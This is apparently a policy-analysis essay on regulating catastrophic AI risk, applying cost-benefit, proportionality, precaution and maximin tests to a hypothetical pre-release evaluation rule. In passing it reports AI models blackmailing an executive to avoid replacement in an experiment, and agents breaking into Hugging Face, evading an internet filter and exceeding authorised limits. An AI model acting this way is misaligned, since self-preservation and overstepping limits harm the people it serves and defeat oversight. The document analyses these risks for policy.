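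Some of the missing evidence is now available. In April 2025 researchers published a test of practical virology, with questions about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44%. A month later Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it with stronger safeguards as a precaution. On cyberattacks, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

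The first evidence on loss of control came from artificial experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm and let them discover that the firm was about to replace them. Some blackmailed an executive to prevent this, in up to 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the result shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including the one at Hugging Face, were real incidents.

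These findings support some claims about catastrophe much better than others.

| Claim | What the evidence supports | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Models can give expert-level advice and improve a novice's plans | How many people would try, and whether they would succeed in a laboratory |
| AI carries out damaging cyberattacks | Agents have broken into real systems | Whether an attack could cause mass death |
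| People lose control of an AI model | Agents have acted outside the limits their developers set | Whether a model could keep evading control once people tried to stop it |
| AI causes human extinction | Some of the early steps are possible | Most of the later steps, and any probability for the whole |

A regulator who wanted to require weapons testing or secure test environments could now offer a European court more than conjecture. On Alexy's scale she could call these dangers "plausible", which may be enough to justify a moderate burden. She would find it much harder to justify a long ban on AI development by citing the risk of extinction, because she would still have to argue from evidence of a break-in at a software platform that AI could kill everyone.

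The new evidence also weakens part of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024. They suspected that forecasts depended mostly on people's prior beliefs, because little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI. An agent breaking out of a test is clearly relevant evidence, but it may leave people as far apart as before. Suppose everyone agrees that such an incident is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, each person should multiply their odds of catastrophe by five. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 1 in 2,000, and one of 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 2 million, so the two still differ by a factor of about a thousand. The $100 million rule that needed a risk of at least 1 in 137,000 would still pass under the first estimate and fail under the second.

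Regulators can make this disagreement matter less by deciding in advance which findings will lead to which measures. People who can't agree on the probability of extinction may still agree that a model should stay off the open internet if it escapes from a test, or that a company should not publish the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such an agreement is easier to reach before the test, when nobody knows whose product will fail.

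## What precaution gives up

If a regulator holds back an AI model after a failed test, patients may wait longer for a treatment that the model would have helped find. Critics of precaution argue that its supporters rarely count such losses, and that the losses can be as large as the harms precaution prevents.

### Danger on every side

Sunstein (2002) made the best-known version of this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*, against strong precaution, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment. He argued that, applied consistently, strong precaution would rule out every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk.

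A precaution can cause deaths by taking away a benefit. Strict testing of medicines protects people from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. A precaution can also expose people to another danger, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. The expense can lead to deaths too, because it leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, although economists dispute the link.

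Sunstein's example is a proposal to cut the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would cause over 100 deaths a year. Each year, the new limit would cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. If every $7 million spent on regulation causes one death, the expense could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. A regulator who refused to accept any serious risk would have to reject both limits.

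AI creates the same problem on a larger scale. Releasing a model might help someone start a pandemic, but banning it might deprive doctors of a tool they need to stop one.

The objection applies much less to weak precaution, which Sunstein calls unobjectionable. It also mostly doesn't apply to EU law, because regulators there must examine the costs of both acting and not acting. The objection doesn't imply that the dangers on each side are equal. A regulator can compare them and choose the smaller, but she is then deciding by weighing risks rather than by precaution. Sunstein thinks people overlook the objection because they notice only one of the dangers, often the unfamiliar one. Deaths for lack of a drug are easy to overlook, for example, because the patients seldom know that the drug could have existed.

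### Miracles

Precaution can also give up benefits that are improbable but enormous. Sunstein calls these "miracles" and describes them as a possible mirror image of worst-case scenarios. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, Rowell (2021) observes that scholars have written a great deal about managing catastrophes and almost nothing about managing best-case scenarios, such as a cure for cancer or the end of mosquito-borne diseases.

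Someone who looks only at the worst case does not weigh it against the possible benefits. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a cure that saves ten million people, and the same chance of killing one million. The expected gain is 1,000 lives, ten times the expected loss of 100.

Sunstein points out that break-even analysis can also rule out a ban if even the lowest estimate of a technology's benefits exceeds its costs. This reasoning fails when the possible costs include human extinction.

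Claims that AI will bring extraordinary benefits deserve the same scepticism as claims that it will cause disaster, since both are easy to invent. A regulator who wants a clear account of how AI could kill a million people should ask for an equally clear account of how it would cure cancer. But benefits and disasters differ in timing, because a cure that doesn't arrive this year may still arrive next year, although too late for some of the people who need it.

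### Innovation as the default

Some critics of precaution want a rival principle. In 2013, European industry groups began promoting an "innovation principle", which asks EU institutions to assess and address each proposed rule's effect on innovation. The European Commission has since adopted a version of it. A requirement to count lost innovation is reasonable, even though some scholars suspect that companies wanted to neutralise the precautionary principle.

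Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that most innovations do good and pose little risk, so governments should encourage them, and that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits". Adam Thierer, who popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation", defends much the same default in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), arguing that people should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm.

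His main argument is that engineers discover what is wrong with a product by using it, so regulators who try to prevent every failure in advance also prevent these discoveries. They will still miss some harms because nobody foresaw them. Like Howell, he would therefore rely mostly on remedies that apply after something goes wrong, such as lawsuits and product recalls.

Such remedies suit ordinary faults better than mass death, and Thierer himself accepts the strictest controls where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threaten life. He gives autonomous weapons as an example. In 2022 he thought the vast majority of AI technologies were nothing like this. His dispute with supporters of precaution is therefore largely about whether the most capable models belong among the exceptions and who has to prove it.

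### Red, amber and green

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) thinks that weak versions of the two principles are compatible because under both, regulators weigh the consequences of mistakes, whether stopping a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. Strong versions conflict because their supporters treat one of these errors as infinitely bad. Kaivanto puts Castro and McLaughlin in this group, along with the strictest advocates of precaution.

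He borrows his model from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about making decisions from unreliable evidence. The regulator first works out how strong the evidence of danger must be:

evidence needed = (chance of harmless × cost of wrongly stopping) / (chance of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing)

She stops the product if a harmful product is at least that many times more likely than a harmless one to produce the evidence.

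In a simplified example, stopping a harmless AI model delays a treatment and leads to 150 deaths, while allowing a dangerous one leads to a million. The regulator has a test that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones fail. Dangerous models are therefore nine times as likely as harmless ones to fail, and one-ninth as likely to pass.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Evidence needed | Best decision |
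|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.015 | Red: stop it even if it passes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | Amber: let the test decide |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | Green: release it even if it fails |

Precaution (red) and permission (green) are two ends of one scale, and in the amber range between them it is best to wait and monitor. If better science improves the test, the amber range widens. If the test is useless, or people don't trust it, the amber range disappears and everyone chooses red or green according to their own estimates. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain why opinion on AI becomes polarised.

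The model sets out a disagreement clearly, but it needs the probabilities that people dispute. Kaivanto acknowledges that opposing interest groups would fight over every input. He also insists that a regulator must specify a measure before estimating its costs of error. Requiring a month of tests and banning an AI model indefinitely could get different colours even if the danger is the same.

### Why sandboxes may not work for general-purpose models

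Regulators can keep a decision in the amber range with a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product under supervision, on a small scale and for a limited time, typically six months. Because few people use the product, neither error can have large consequences while the regulator learns. By 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes around the world, most famously for financial products, and the AI Act requires EU member states to set them up for AI. Britain's medicines regulator runs one for AI medical devices.

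Kaivanto argues that this approach does not work for general-purpose models. The regulator of a medical device knows what the device is for and roughly who will use it, but a general-purpose model has an open-ended list of uses, and its users include careless people and criminals. Nobody can list all the possible errors, let alone estimate the harm each would cause. People can also run some models on their own computers, so these models spread easily across borders.

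He is right about judging the model as a whole, but a regulator can still test for one danger at a time. She can find out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen without knowing all its other uses. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 raise a more literal problem, which is that a sandbox limits the damage only if the model stays inside it.

### A year's delay, counted in lives

A simple sum shows how much safety a delay must buy. Suppose advanced AI would avert a million deaths a year, so that holding it back for a year costs a million lives. Extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive. Counting nobody else, the delay saves lives if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than:

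1 million / 8 billion = 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000

The threshold rises with the benefits. It is 0.125 percentage points if AI would avert ten million deaths a year, and 0.75 if it would avert 60 million, roughly the number of people who die each year. The estimate should use the deaths that mature AI would avert, because a delay at the start also postpones the benefits of every later year.

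For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it would remove at least 1/800 of that risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, the delay would have to remove about a thirtieth of the risk. At 1 in 10,000, it would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk.

The calculation counts all deaths equally. If AI mainly gave old people another ten years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would fall to about 0.003 percentage points. Including catastrophes that don't kill everyone would also favour delay. The weakest assumption is that a year's delay reduces the risk at all. Whether it does depends on what people do with the year.

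### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when society should use a technology that might make everyone rich or kill them. In his first model, society decides how long to use AI, which raises income by 10% for each year of use but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% figure.

Using AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as:

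value of a year of life / yearly income < growth rate / yearly risk

An American's year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. Society should use AI only while this ratio is below the growth rate with AI divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that limit is 10, so society should start using AI. The ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is only 5, so society should never start.

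How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma).

| γ | Years of use | Income multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowly) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 (faster) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 (faster still) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The first two rows differ because welfare rises without limit as income grows when γ is 1, but has a ceiling when γ is 2. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives the average American a welfare of 6 today, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Even infinite wealth is then worth a risk of at most 1 in 7. That limit falls to about 7% once we allow for the growth people would enjoy without AI.

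### If AI also makes people live longer

In Jones's second model, society chooses between adopting AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, and never adopting it. He also considers a case where AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
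|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than money does, because the benefit of extra income levels off and the benefit of extra years does not. Deaths caused by AI and cures it provides can also both be measured in years of life. Caring more about future generations can then favour taking risks, since they would live longer too. With γ at 2 and infinite income, switching to very little discounting of the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

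The 29% figure compares adopting AI now with never having it, so it does not follow that a regulator should accept a 29% risk today. Most proposals would only postpone AI, which would preserve nearly all the benefits. Halving a 1% death rate would avert 40 million deaths a year among eight billion people, so by the earlier calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

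Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers delay and counts only people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if a woman has 40 years left but would live another 1,000 with safe superintelligence, developing it increases her life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 96%.

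Bostrom's earlier argument for prioritizing extinction risk relied on future generations, and he stresses in his post sharing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the new analysis leaves out that perspective. The comparison to surgery also has a weakness, because a patient consents to the risk of her own operation, but an AI company would be imposing risk on eight billion people. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI might kill him before he turns 65, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

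Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to develop AI quickly but pause briefly before fully deploying it. That seems sensible, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from speculating about one.

### What waiting is worth

Arbel and colleagues favour caution because later generations can still develop AI, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Option value is the economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this value counts against building on wilderness while people are still learning what the wilderness is worth, because they can still build later but can't restore wilderness they have built on.

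Suppose releasing a model would bring society $10 billion if it is safe and cost $100 billion if it isn't, and the chance of danger is 5%. Waiting a year for tests would reduce the benefit to $9 billion. The expected values are:

- release now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = $4.5 billion
- wait, and the tests catch every danger: 0.95 × 9 = $8.55 billion
- wait, and the tests teach nothing: 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = $3.55 billion

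Waiting is worthwhile here if the tests would catch at least about a fifth of dangerous models. The value of waiting comes from what people learn, so a pause without useful research only postpones the same risk.

Waiting still leads to deaths, and temporary rules may stay in force. Technology Liberation Front cites a 2017 survey in which the consultancy Deloitte found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. Companies can also use the argument for waiting, by asking regulators to hold off on a rule until there is more evidence. Circular A-4 directs agencies to consider delaying a rule when data are lacking, but warns that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes its costs hard to calculate.

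In a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) added a six-month pause to Jones's first model. He assumed the pause would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, and that AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raised the value of the future by about 3% in the best case, but in most cases lowered it slightly, by up to roughly 0.4%. One reason is that people whose benefit from extra money falls quickly as they get richer would use the AI only briefly, so a small cut in its yearly risk does little for them. The model does not include lives saved by AI or by safety research elsewhere, and Houlden warns against taking its results too literally.

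### When development moves elsewhere

All these calculations depend on a delay actually slowing AI. If one country holds its companies back, engineers and investors may move abroad, or foreign competitors may catch up. Kaivanto cites models of technology races in which teams take less care over safety to win, and sees no clear evidence of globally coordinated regulation.

Suppose a country's one-year pause would cut the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points if nothing else changed. If careless developers abroad then add 0.02 points to the risk, the net cut is 0.03 points, still above the break-even threshold of 0.0125. If they add 0.04 points, the net cut is only 0.01, and the pause appears to cause more deaths than it prevents.

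But critics tend to forget that displacement also reduces what the pause gives up. A treatment that foreign developers discover still saves lives. If they supplied half of the lost benefits, the pause would lead to 500,000 deaths instead of a million, and the threshold would fall to 0.00625 points. The pause would then be worthwhile even with a net cut of 0.01 points.

The objection is therefore strongest when the dangerous work moves abroad without the useful work. It is weaker when foreign companies depend on the restricting country for chips or expertise, because that country's government can then slow development elsewhere, which most governments can't do.

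### The pauses of 2026

Companies have recently tried very short delays. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, Axios reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using riskier training environments for several weeks.

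OpenAI went further in late September, saying it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents probing American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

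These pauses show that a company can stop selected work at short notice without shutting down. They probably caused few deaths. Even if a two-week delay postponed benefits that would save a million lives a year, it would lead to about 38,000 deaths, and cutting the chance of extinction by roughly 1 in 200,000 would offset that loss. Nobody has measured whether the pauses reduced the risk by that much. If the Press Trust of India's account is right, an agent got past its controls again less than a month after the August run resumed, which suggests that the first pause did not solve the problem.

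The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses are a poor guide to a pause of several years. Both companies stopped to fix particular failures, kept their staff and continued to sell existing models. A long pause would have no such obvious end point, and the company would have to persuade employees and investors to wait. Competitors would also have time to respond. Google announced a new flagship model within a week of OpenAI's September pause. It must have started work on the model long before, so the timing is evidence only that one company's restraint did not hold back the others, not that the pause moved any development to Google.

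## One AI safety rule under each test

Suppose a government adopts a safety rule for the largest AI models, those above California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations. The rule and its costs are hypothetical.

- Independent evaluators test every such model before release.
- They check it against danger levels that the government set in advance, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or escaping from a test environment.
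- If the model crosses one of these levels, the developer may not release it until new safeguards bring it back below.

In the first case, compliance costs $2 billion a year, mostly for evaluators and computing time. In the second, the rule also delays useful models, which costs society a further $50 billion a year in benefits. If a life is valued at about $10 million, the rule has to save 200 lives a year to cover its cost in the first case and 5,200 in the second.

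Governments may soon face this choice. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of its panel in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic had already released both.

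### Cost-benefit analysis

An American agency would probably use break-even analysis, because it has no agreed probability to start from:

required yearly cut in risk = yearly cost / (deaths × $10 million)

| Catastrophe | Value of the loss | Cut needed, compliance only | Cut needed with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 0.02 percentage points (1 in 5,000) | 0.52 percentage points (1 in 190) |
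| A tenth of Americans die (34 million) | $340 trillion | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 6,500 |
| All 340 million Americans die | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 65,000 |

If the chance of a million deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, a rule that eliminated that risk would save 100 expected lives a year, worth $1 billion, and would still fail the test in the first row. The table assumes that the agency counts every victim. If it counted only Americans, who would be about 4% of the victims in a worldwide disaster, the rule would have to cut the risk by 0.47 percentage points, or 12 with delay.

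Some experts put the risk high enough that the rule could still pass. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at more than 10% for 18 of those risks if nothing changed. A 10% chance over that period is about 2% a year, so the rule would have to remove 1% of one such risk to pass, or 26% if delay is counted.

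But the survey's examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. For a loss of that size, the rule would have to eliminate the entire yearly risk of two percentage points to be worth its cost even without a delay, and no cut would be large enough to cover the cost of delay. We therefore can't use the survey to settle the million-death case unless we know which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

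For extinction, the superforecasters of 2022 gave a median of 0.38% by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is:

0.38% / 78 ≈ 0.0049% a year, or about 1 in 20,500

The rule would have to remove about 1% of this risk to break even, or about 31% with delay.

The newest forecasts are for a smaller disaster, the death of about a tenth of humanity, so the calculation has to use the middle row of the break-even table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an expert estimate of 2% by 2050, with no assumption about the pace of progress. It also introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI-generated forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 is less than 5% in these forecasts.

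| Forecast | Yearly risk, spread evenly | Share the rule must remove | Share with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,500 | 1.2% | 31% |
| Experts, 2026: a tenth of humanity, 2% by 2050 | 1 in 1,200 | 0.7% | 18% |
| The same experts, slow AI progress: 2% by 2100 | 1 in 3,700 | 2.2% | 57% |
| The same experts, rapid AI progress: 10% by 2100 | 1 in 740 | 0.4% | 11% |
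| AI models, 2026: about a tenth of humanity, under 5% by 2050 | Below 1 in 480 | Over 0.3% | Over 7% |

The newer numbers change the result only modestly. On the experts' 2% estimate, the yearly risk is about 17 times the superforecasters' risk of extinction, but the loss is a tenth as large, so the expected loss is about 1.7 times as large. The AI models' forecasts are weak support for the human ones, because the models may have learned from the same published estimates.

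Spreading the risk evenly is the more doubtful step. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Over those four and a half years, the rule with delay would have to remove about 86% of the risk in the slow case but only 7% in the rapid one. According to Portfolio, the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a median date of 2042 for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If most of the danger comes after that, the rule would prevent little in its first years, although evaluators might learn how to test during them.

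An agency would then have to decide whether the rule could realistically remove 1.2% of the extinction risk, or even 31%. Suppose half of the risk comes from releases the rule covers, and the rest from smaller models, foreign models and models companies use only internally. To remove 1.2% of the total risk, evaluators would need to stop about one in 40 of the disasters that covered releases would otherwise cause, and to remove 31% they would need to stop nearly two in three. The agency could make a reasonable case for the first figure by explaining how the tests work, but nobody has evidence for the second.

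The rule therefore probably passes the cost-benefit test for extinction risk if it costs $2 billion, but the case is much weaker if it costs $52 billion. An agency can't simply choose between these two costs, because a large part of the delay would come from models failing the evaluation. If those models failed because they were dangerous, the risk would be higher than many forecasters think, and the delay might be worth paying for. If the tests often failed harmless models, society would lose the $50 billion that the delay costs and gain little safety.

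### Proportionality

Suppose the EU's legislature adopts the same rule and a developer challenges it. Preventing mass death is a legitimate aim, and the rule is suitable if it helps even a little. It passes that test because it could keep a dangerous model away from the public, even though it would not have stopped the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents broke in during an evaluation, before any release.

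The developer would have a better chance on necessity, where it could propose several less restrictive measures:

- **Testing by the developer itself.** This is less intrusive, but the developer has an interest in passing and would struggle to show that its tests are as reliable.
- **Cheap tests first.** Evaluators would do the full evaluation only if necessary, as Mougan and colleagues recommend. For models that clearly lack the dangerous ability, this should work about as well, so lawmakers would be wise to build it into the rule.
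- **Limited release.** The developer would offer the model to vetted customers on its own servers while testing continued. This might protect the public equally well from some dangers, but not if someone stole the model or the developer published its weights.
- **Release with a power of recall.** This suits a model that does harm slowly. It does not work once people have copied the weights, or if one user can cause a disaster within days.

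A court would probably accept independent testing as necessary. It might be less willing to accept a complete market ban on every model that crosses a danger level, since limited release could sometimes be as safe. A rule that allowed limited release in those cases would be easier to defend and would reduce the $50 billion.

The outcome of the balancing step depends on how heavy the burden is. If ten developers shared the compliance cost, each would pay $200 million a year, which is a moderate burden at most for a very large company. On Alexy's scale, plausible evidence of a grave danger justifies a moderate burden, but not the serious burden of holding back a finished model.

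However, the rule holds back a model only after it has failed an evaluation, so there is evidence about that particular model. If a court treated the danger as certain, the score would be 4 against 4 and the decision could stand. The developer would reply, fairly, that the evaluation proves the model has an ability, not that a disaster is coming. A court might then settle on a reliability score somewhere in between, which the formula doesn't include.

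Mougan and colleagues add that a regulator should consider how far a company's difficulties are "self-inflicted". A developer that planned its launch for the week after training ended could not reasonably blame the rule for the whole delay. Patients and small businesses could also lose more from a delay than the company that brings the case. *From Turing to Tomorrow (2025)*, on British AI policy, suggests that competition may leave most of AI's economic value with its users.

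Since an EU court annuls legislation only for a manifest error, it would probably uphold the rule in both cases.

### Precaution

The EU's precautionary principle requires scientific indications of danger but no probability, which helps because the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A regulator would struggle to meet the EU requirement with Hinton's number alone, but she could rely on tests in which models gave expert-level help with virology and on the break-ins by AI agents.

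She should base the rule on weapons and cyberattacks, because the later steps towards extinction are still mostly conjecture. This makes it hard to use the same argument under every test. The rule passes the cost-benefit analysis most easily for extinction, where the scientific evidence is weakest, and is harder to justify for a million deaths, even though the evidence is better.

The Commission's other conditions would shape the rule more than block it. The regulator would have to examine the $50 billion before adopting the rule, or a court could annul it, as one did the limits on fipronil. Developers above the threshold could also complain of discrimination if smaller models had the same dangerous abilities but were exempt from testing. The regulator could reply that the threshold is a practical place to start, but that would become less convincing if small models kept exceeding the danger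 levels.

Review is harder, because a regulator can't wait to see whether a catastrophe happens. Harford thinks AIRO has the advantage of also covering smaller disasters, which we can observe and which might teach us about larger ones. The 2026 panel put the chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%, and thought that such a disaster, if it happened by then, was as likely as not to come by 2035. That suggests about a 31% chance by 2035, so a review in that year would probably have no such event to study.

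The evaluations themselves would supply evidence much sooner. The regulator could review the danger levels every two years, for instance, and check how many models had crossed them, whether the safeguards on released models had held, and whether any model that passed had later done what the tests were meant to detect. If models kept failing the tests because of abilities that turned out to be harmless in use, she should relax the rule. The rule is a sound use of precaution if it includes this kind of review.

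The precautionary principle would permit the rule but not require it. A supporter of strong precaution would consider the rule too weak, because it lets a developer release any model in which the evaluators find nothing wrong, even if the developer has not shown that the model is safe.

### Maximin

Maximin doesn't help decide whether to adopt the rule, because extinction is the worst outcome with or without it. Even under the rule, evaluators could miss the dangerous ability, or the model could escape before release.

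Read very strictly, maximin might even count against the rule. If everyone dies in either case, people under the rule will have been slightly poorer until then because they paid $2 billion a year for it. Nobody would reject a safety rule for that reason, but comparing only the worst outcomes leads to that conclusion when no option can remove the worst one.

A supporter who counted only realistic outcomes might ignore any yearly risk below 1 in a million. If the risk is 1 in 20,500, as the superforecasters estimated, the rule would have to remove about 98% of it to bring it below that threshold, far more than it needs to remove to pass the cost-benefit test.

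Rawls's condition is that the chooser cares little about what she gives up. That may be true of the $2 billion, but it is hardly true of $50 billion a year in delayed benefits.

### Expected value with future generations

An expected-value calculation that includes future generations strongly favours the rule. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at $10 million each, extinction would cost $10^23. The rule then breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by:

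- $2 billion / $10^23 = 1 in 50 trillion;
- $52 billion / $10^23 ≈ 1 in 1.9 trillion, with delay.

At these figures, the difference between the two costs hardly matters. Even a much harsher rule that cost $30 trillion a year, roughly the output of the American economy, would need to cut the risk by only 1 in 3.3 billion to pass. The calculation would therefore support shutting down the industry almost as readily as it supports testing.

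*Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)*, which discusses the safety cases that AI developers make for their models, describes a similar difficulty. If there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm appears to be infinite. The paper proposes the British "as low as reasonably practicable" test. The test would stop a regulator from spending the whole economy on AI safety, but she would still have to estimate what each further precaution achieved.

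Thorstad's more modest model gives a less extreme answer. If each century is worth ten billion lives and the risk stays constant, removing a given share of one year's risk is worth that share of 100 million lives. The rule needs to remove 1/500,000 of that year's risk, or about 1/19,000 with delay. These shares don't depend on how large the risk is, so the superforecasters and the most worried researchers would set the same target.

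Once future lives count this heavily, the result depends mainly on whether the rule lowers or raises the risk of extinction. If the rule pushed development towards less careful companies and raised the yearly risk by as little as 1 in a trillion, it would fail by the same calculation. Few people could be confident about an effect that small in either direction. Anyone relying on this calculation therefore needs a good account of how the rule affects the whole industry, which forecasts of the total risk do not provide.

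### What the sums leave out

Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If their forecasts include the effect of rules like this one, the risk without the rule is higher than they forecast. But companies already take some precautions voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it withheld its Mythos model, so an agency should credit the rule only with the safety it adds to what companies would have done anyway.

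The sums also treat each year separately. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, people can use them for decades, so stopping one release may lower the risk in many later years. This favours the rule, as does the knowledge evaluators gain, which they could use to design cheaper and more accurate tests.

The $50 billion is a guess and could be far too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If the rule delayed a benefit of that size by one week, about 22,000 more people would die, more than four times the 5,000 lives that $50 billion represents.

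Most of those people would live outside the United States, so an agency that counted them should also count foreigners who might die in a catastrophe. With all eight billion people included, the rule would break even if it cut extinction risk by 1 in 40 million, or by 1 in 1.5 million with delay. Adding the 22,000 deaths to one year's costs would raise the required cut to about 1 in 290,000. That is still smaller than the 1 in 65,000 required when counting only Americans, so counting everyone makes the rule easier to justify even though it makes delay look worse.

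A larger omission is what other countries do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that strict, broad British rules might deny people in Britain the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk, but that doing nothing would leave the government few tools to protect them. The United States has more influence because more of the largest developers are based there. A smaller country might be unable to remove even 1% of the worldwide risk, while its own citizens would still bear most of the delay.

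Each test therefore depends on a different fact about the rule, and new evidence could change some answers but not others.

| Test | Deciding input | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Share of the risk that the rule removes | For extinction, probably passes at $2 billion a year; doubtful at $52 billion | At $2 billion, evidence that evaluators miss almost every dangerous model; at $52 billion, evidence that they catch most |
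| Proportionality | Whether a milder measure works as well, and how plausible the danger is | Testing stands; withholding is defensible after a failed evaluation | Proof that self-testing or limited release is equally safe |
| EU precautionary principle | Scientific indications of danger, and regular review | Regulators may adopt the rule against weapons and cyberattacks | Evidence that the tests do not track real danger, no impact assessment, or no real review |
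| Maximin | Whether extinction remains possible under the rule | Cannot rank the options | A rule that made extinction impossible or unrealistic |
| Expected value with future generations | Whether the rule lowers or raises the risk of extinction | Adopt the rule at either cost | Evidence that it moves development to less careful companies and raises the total risk |
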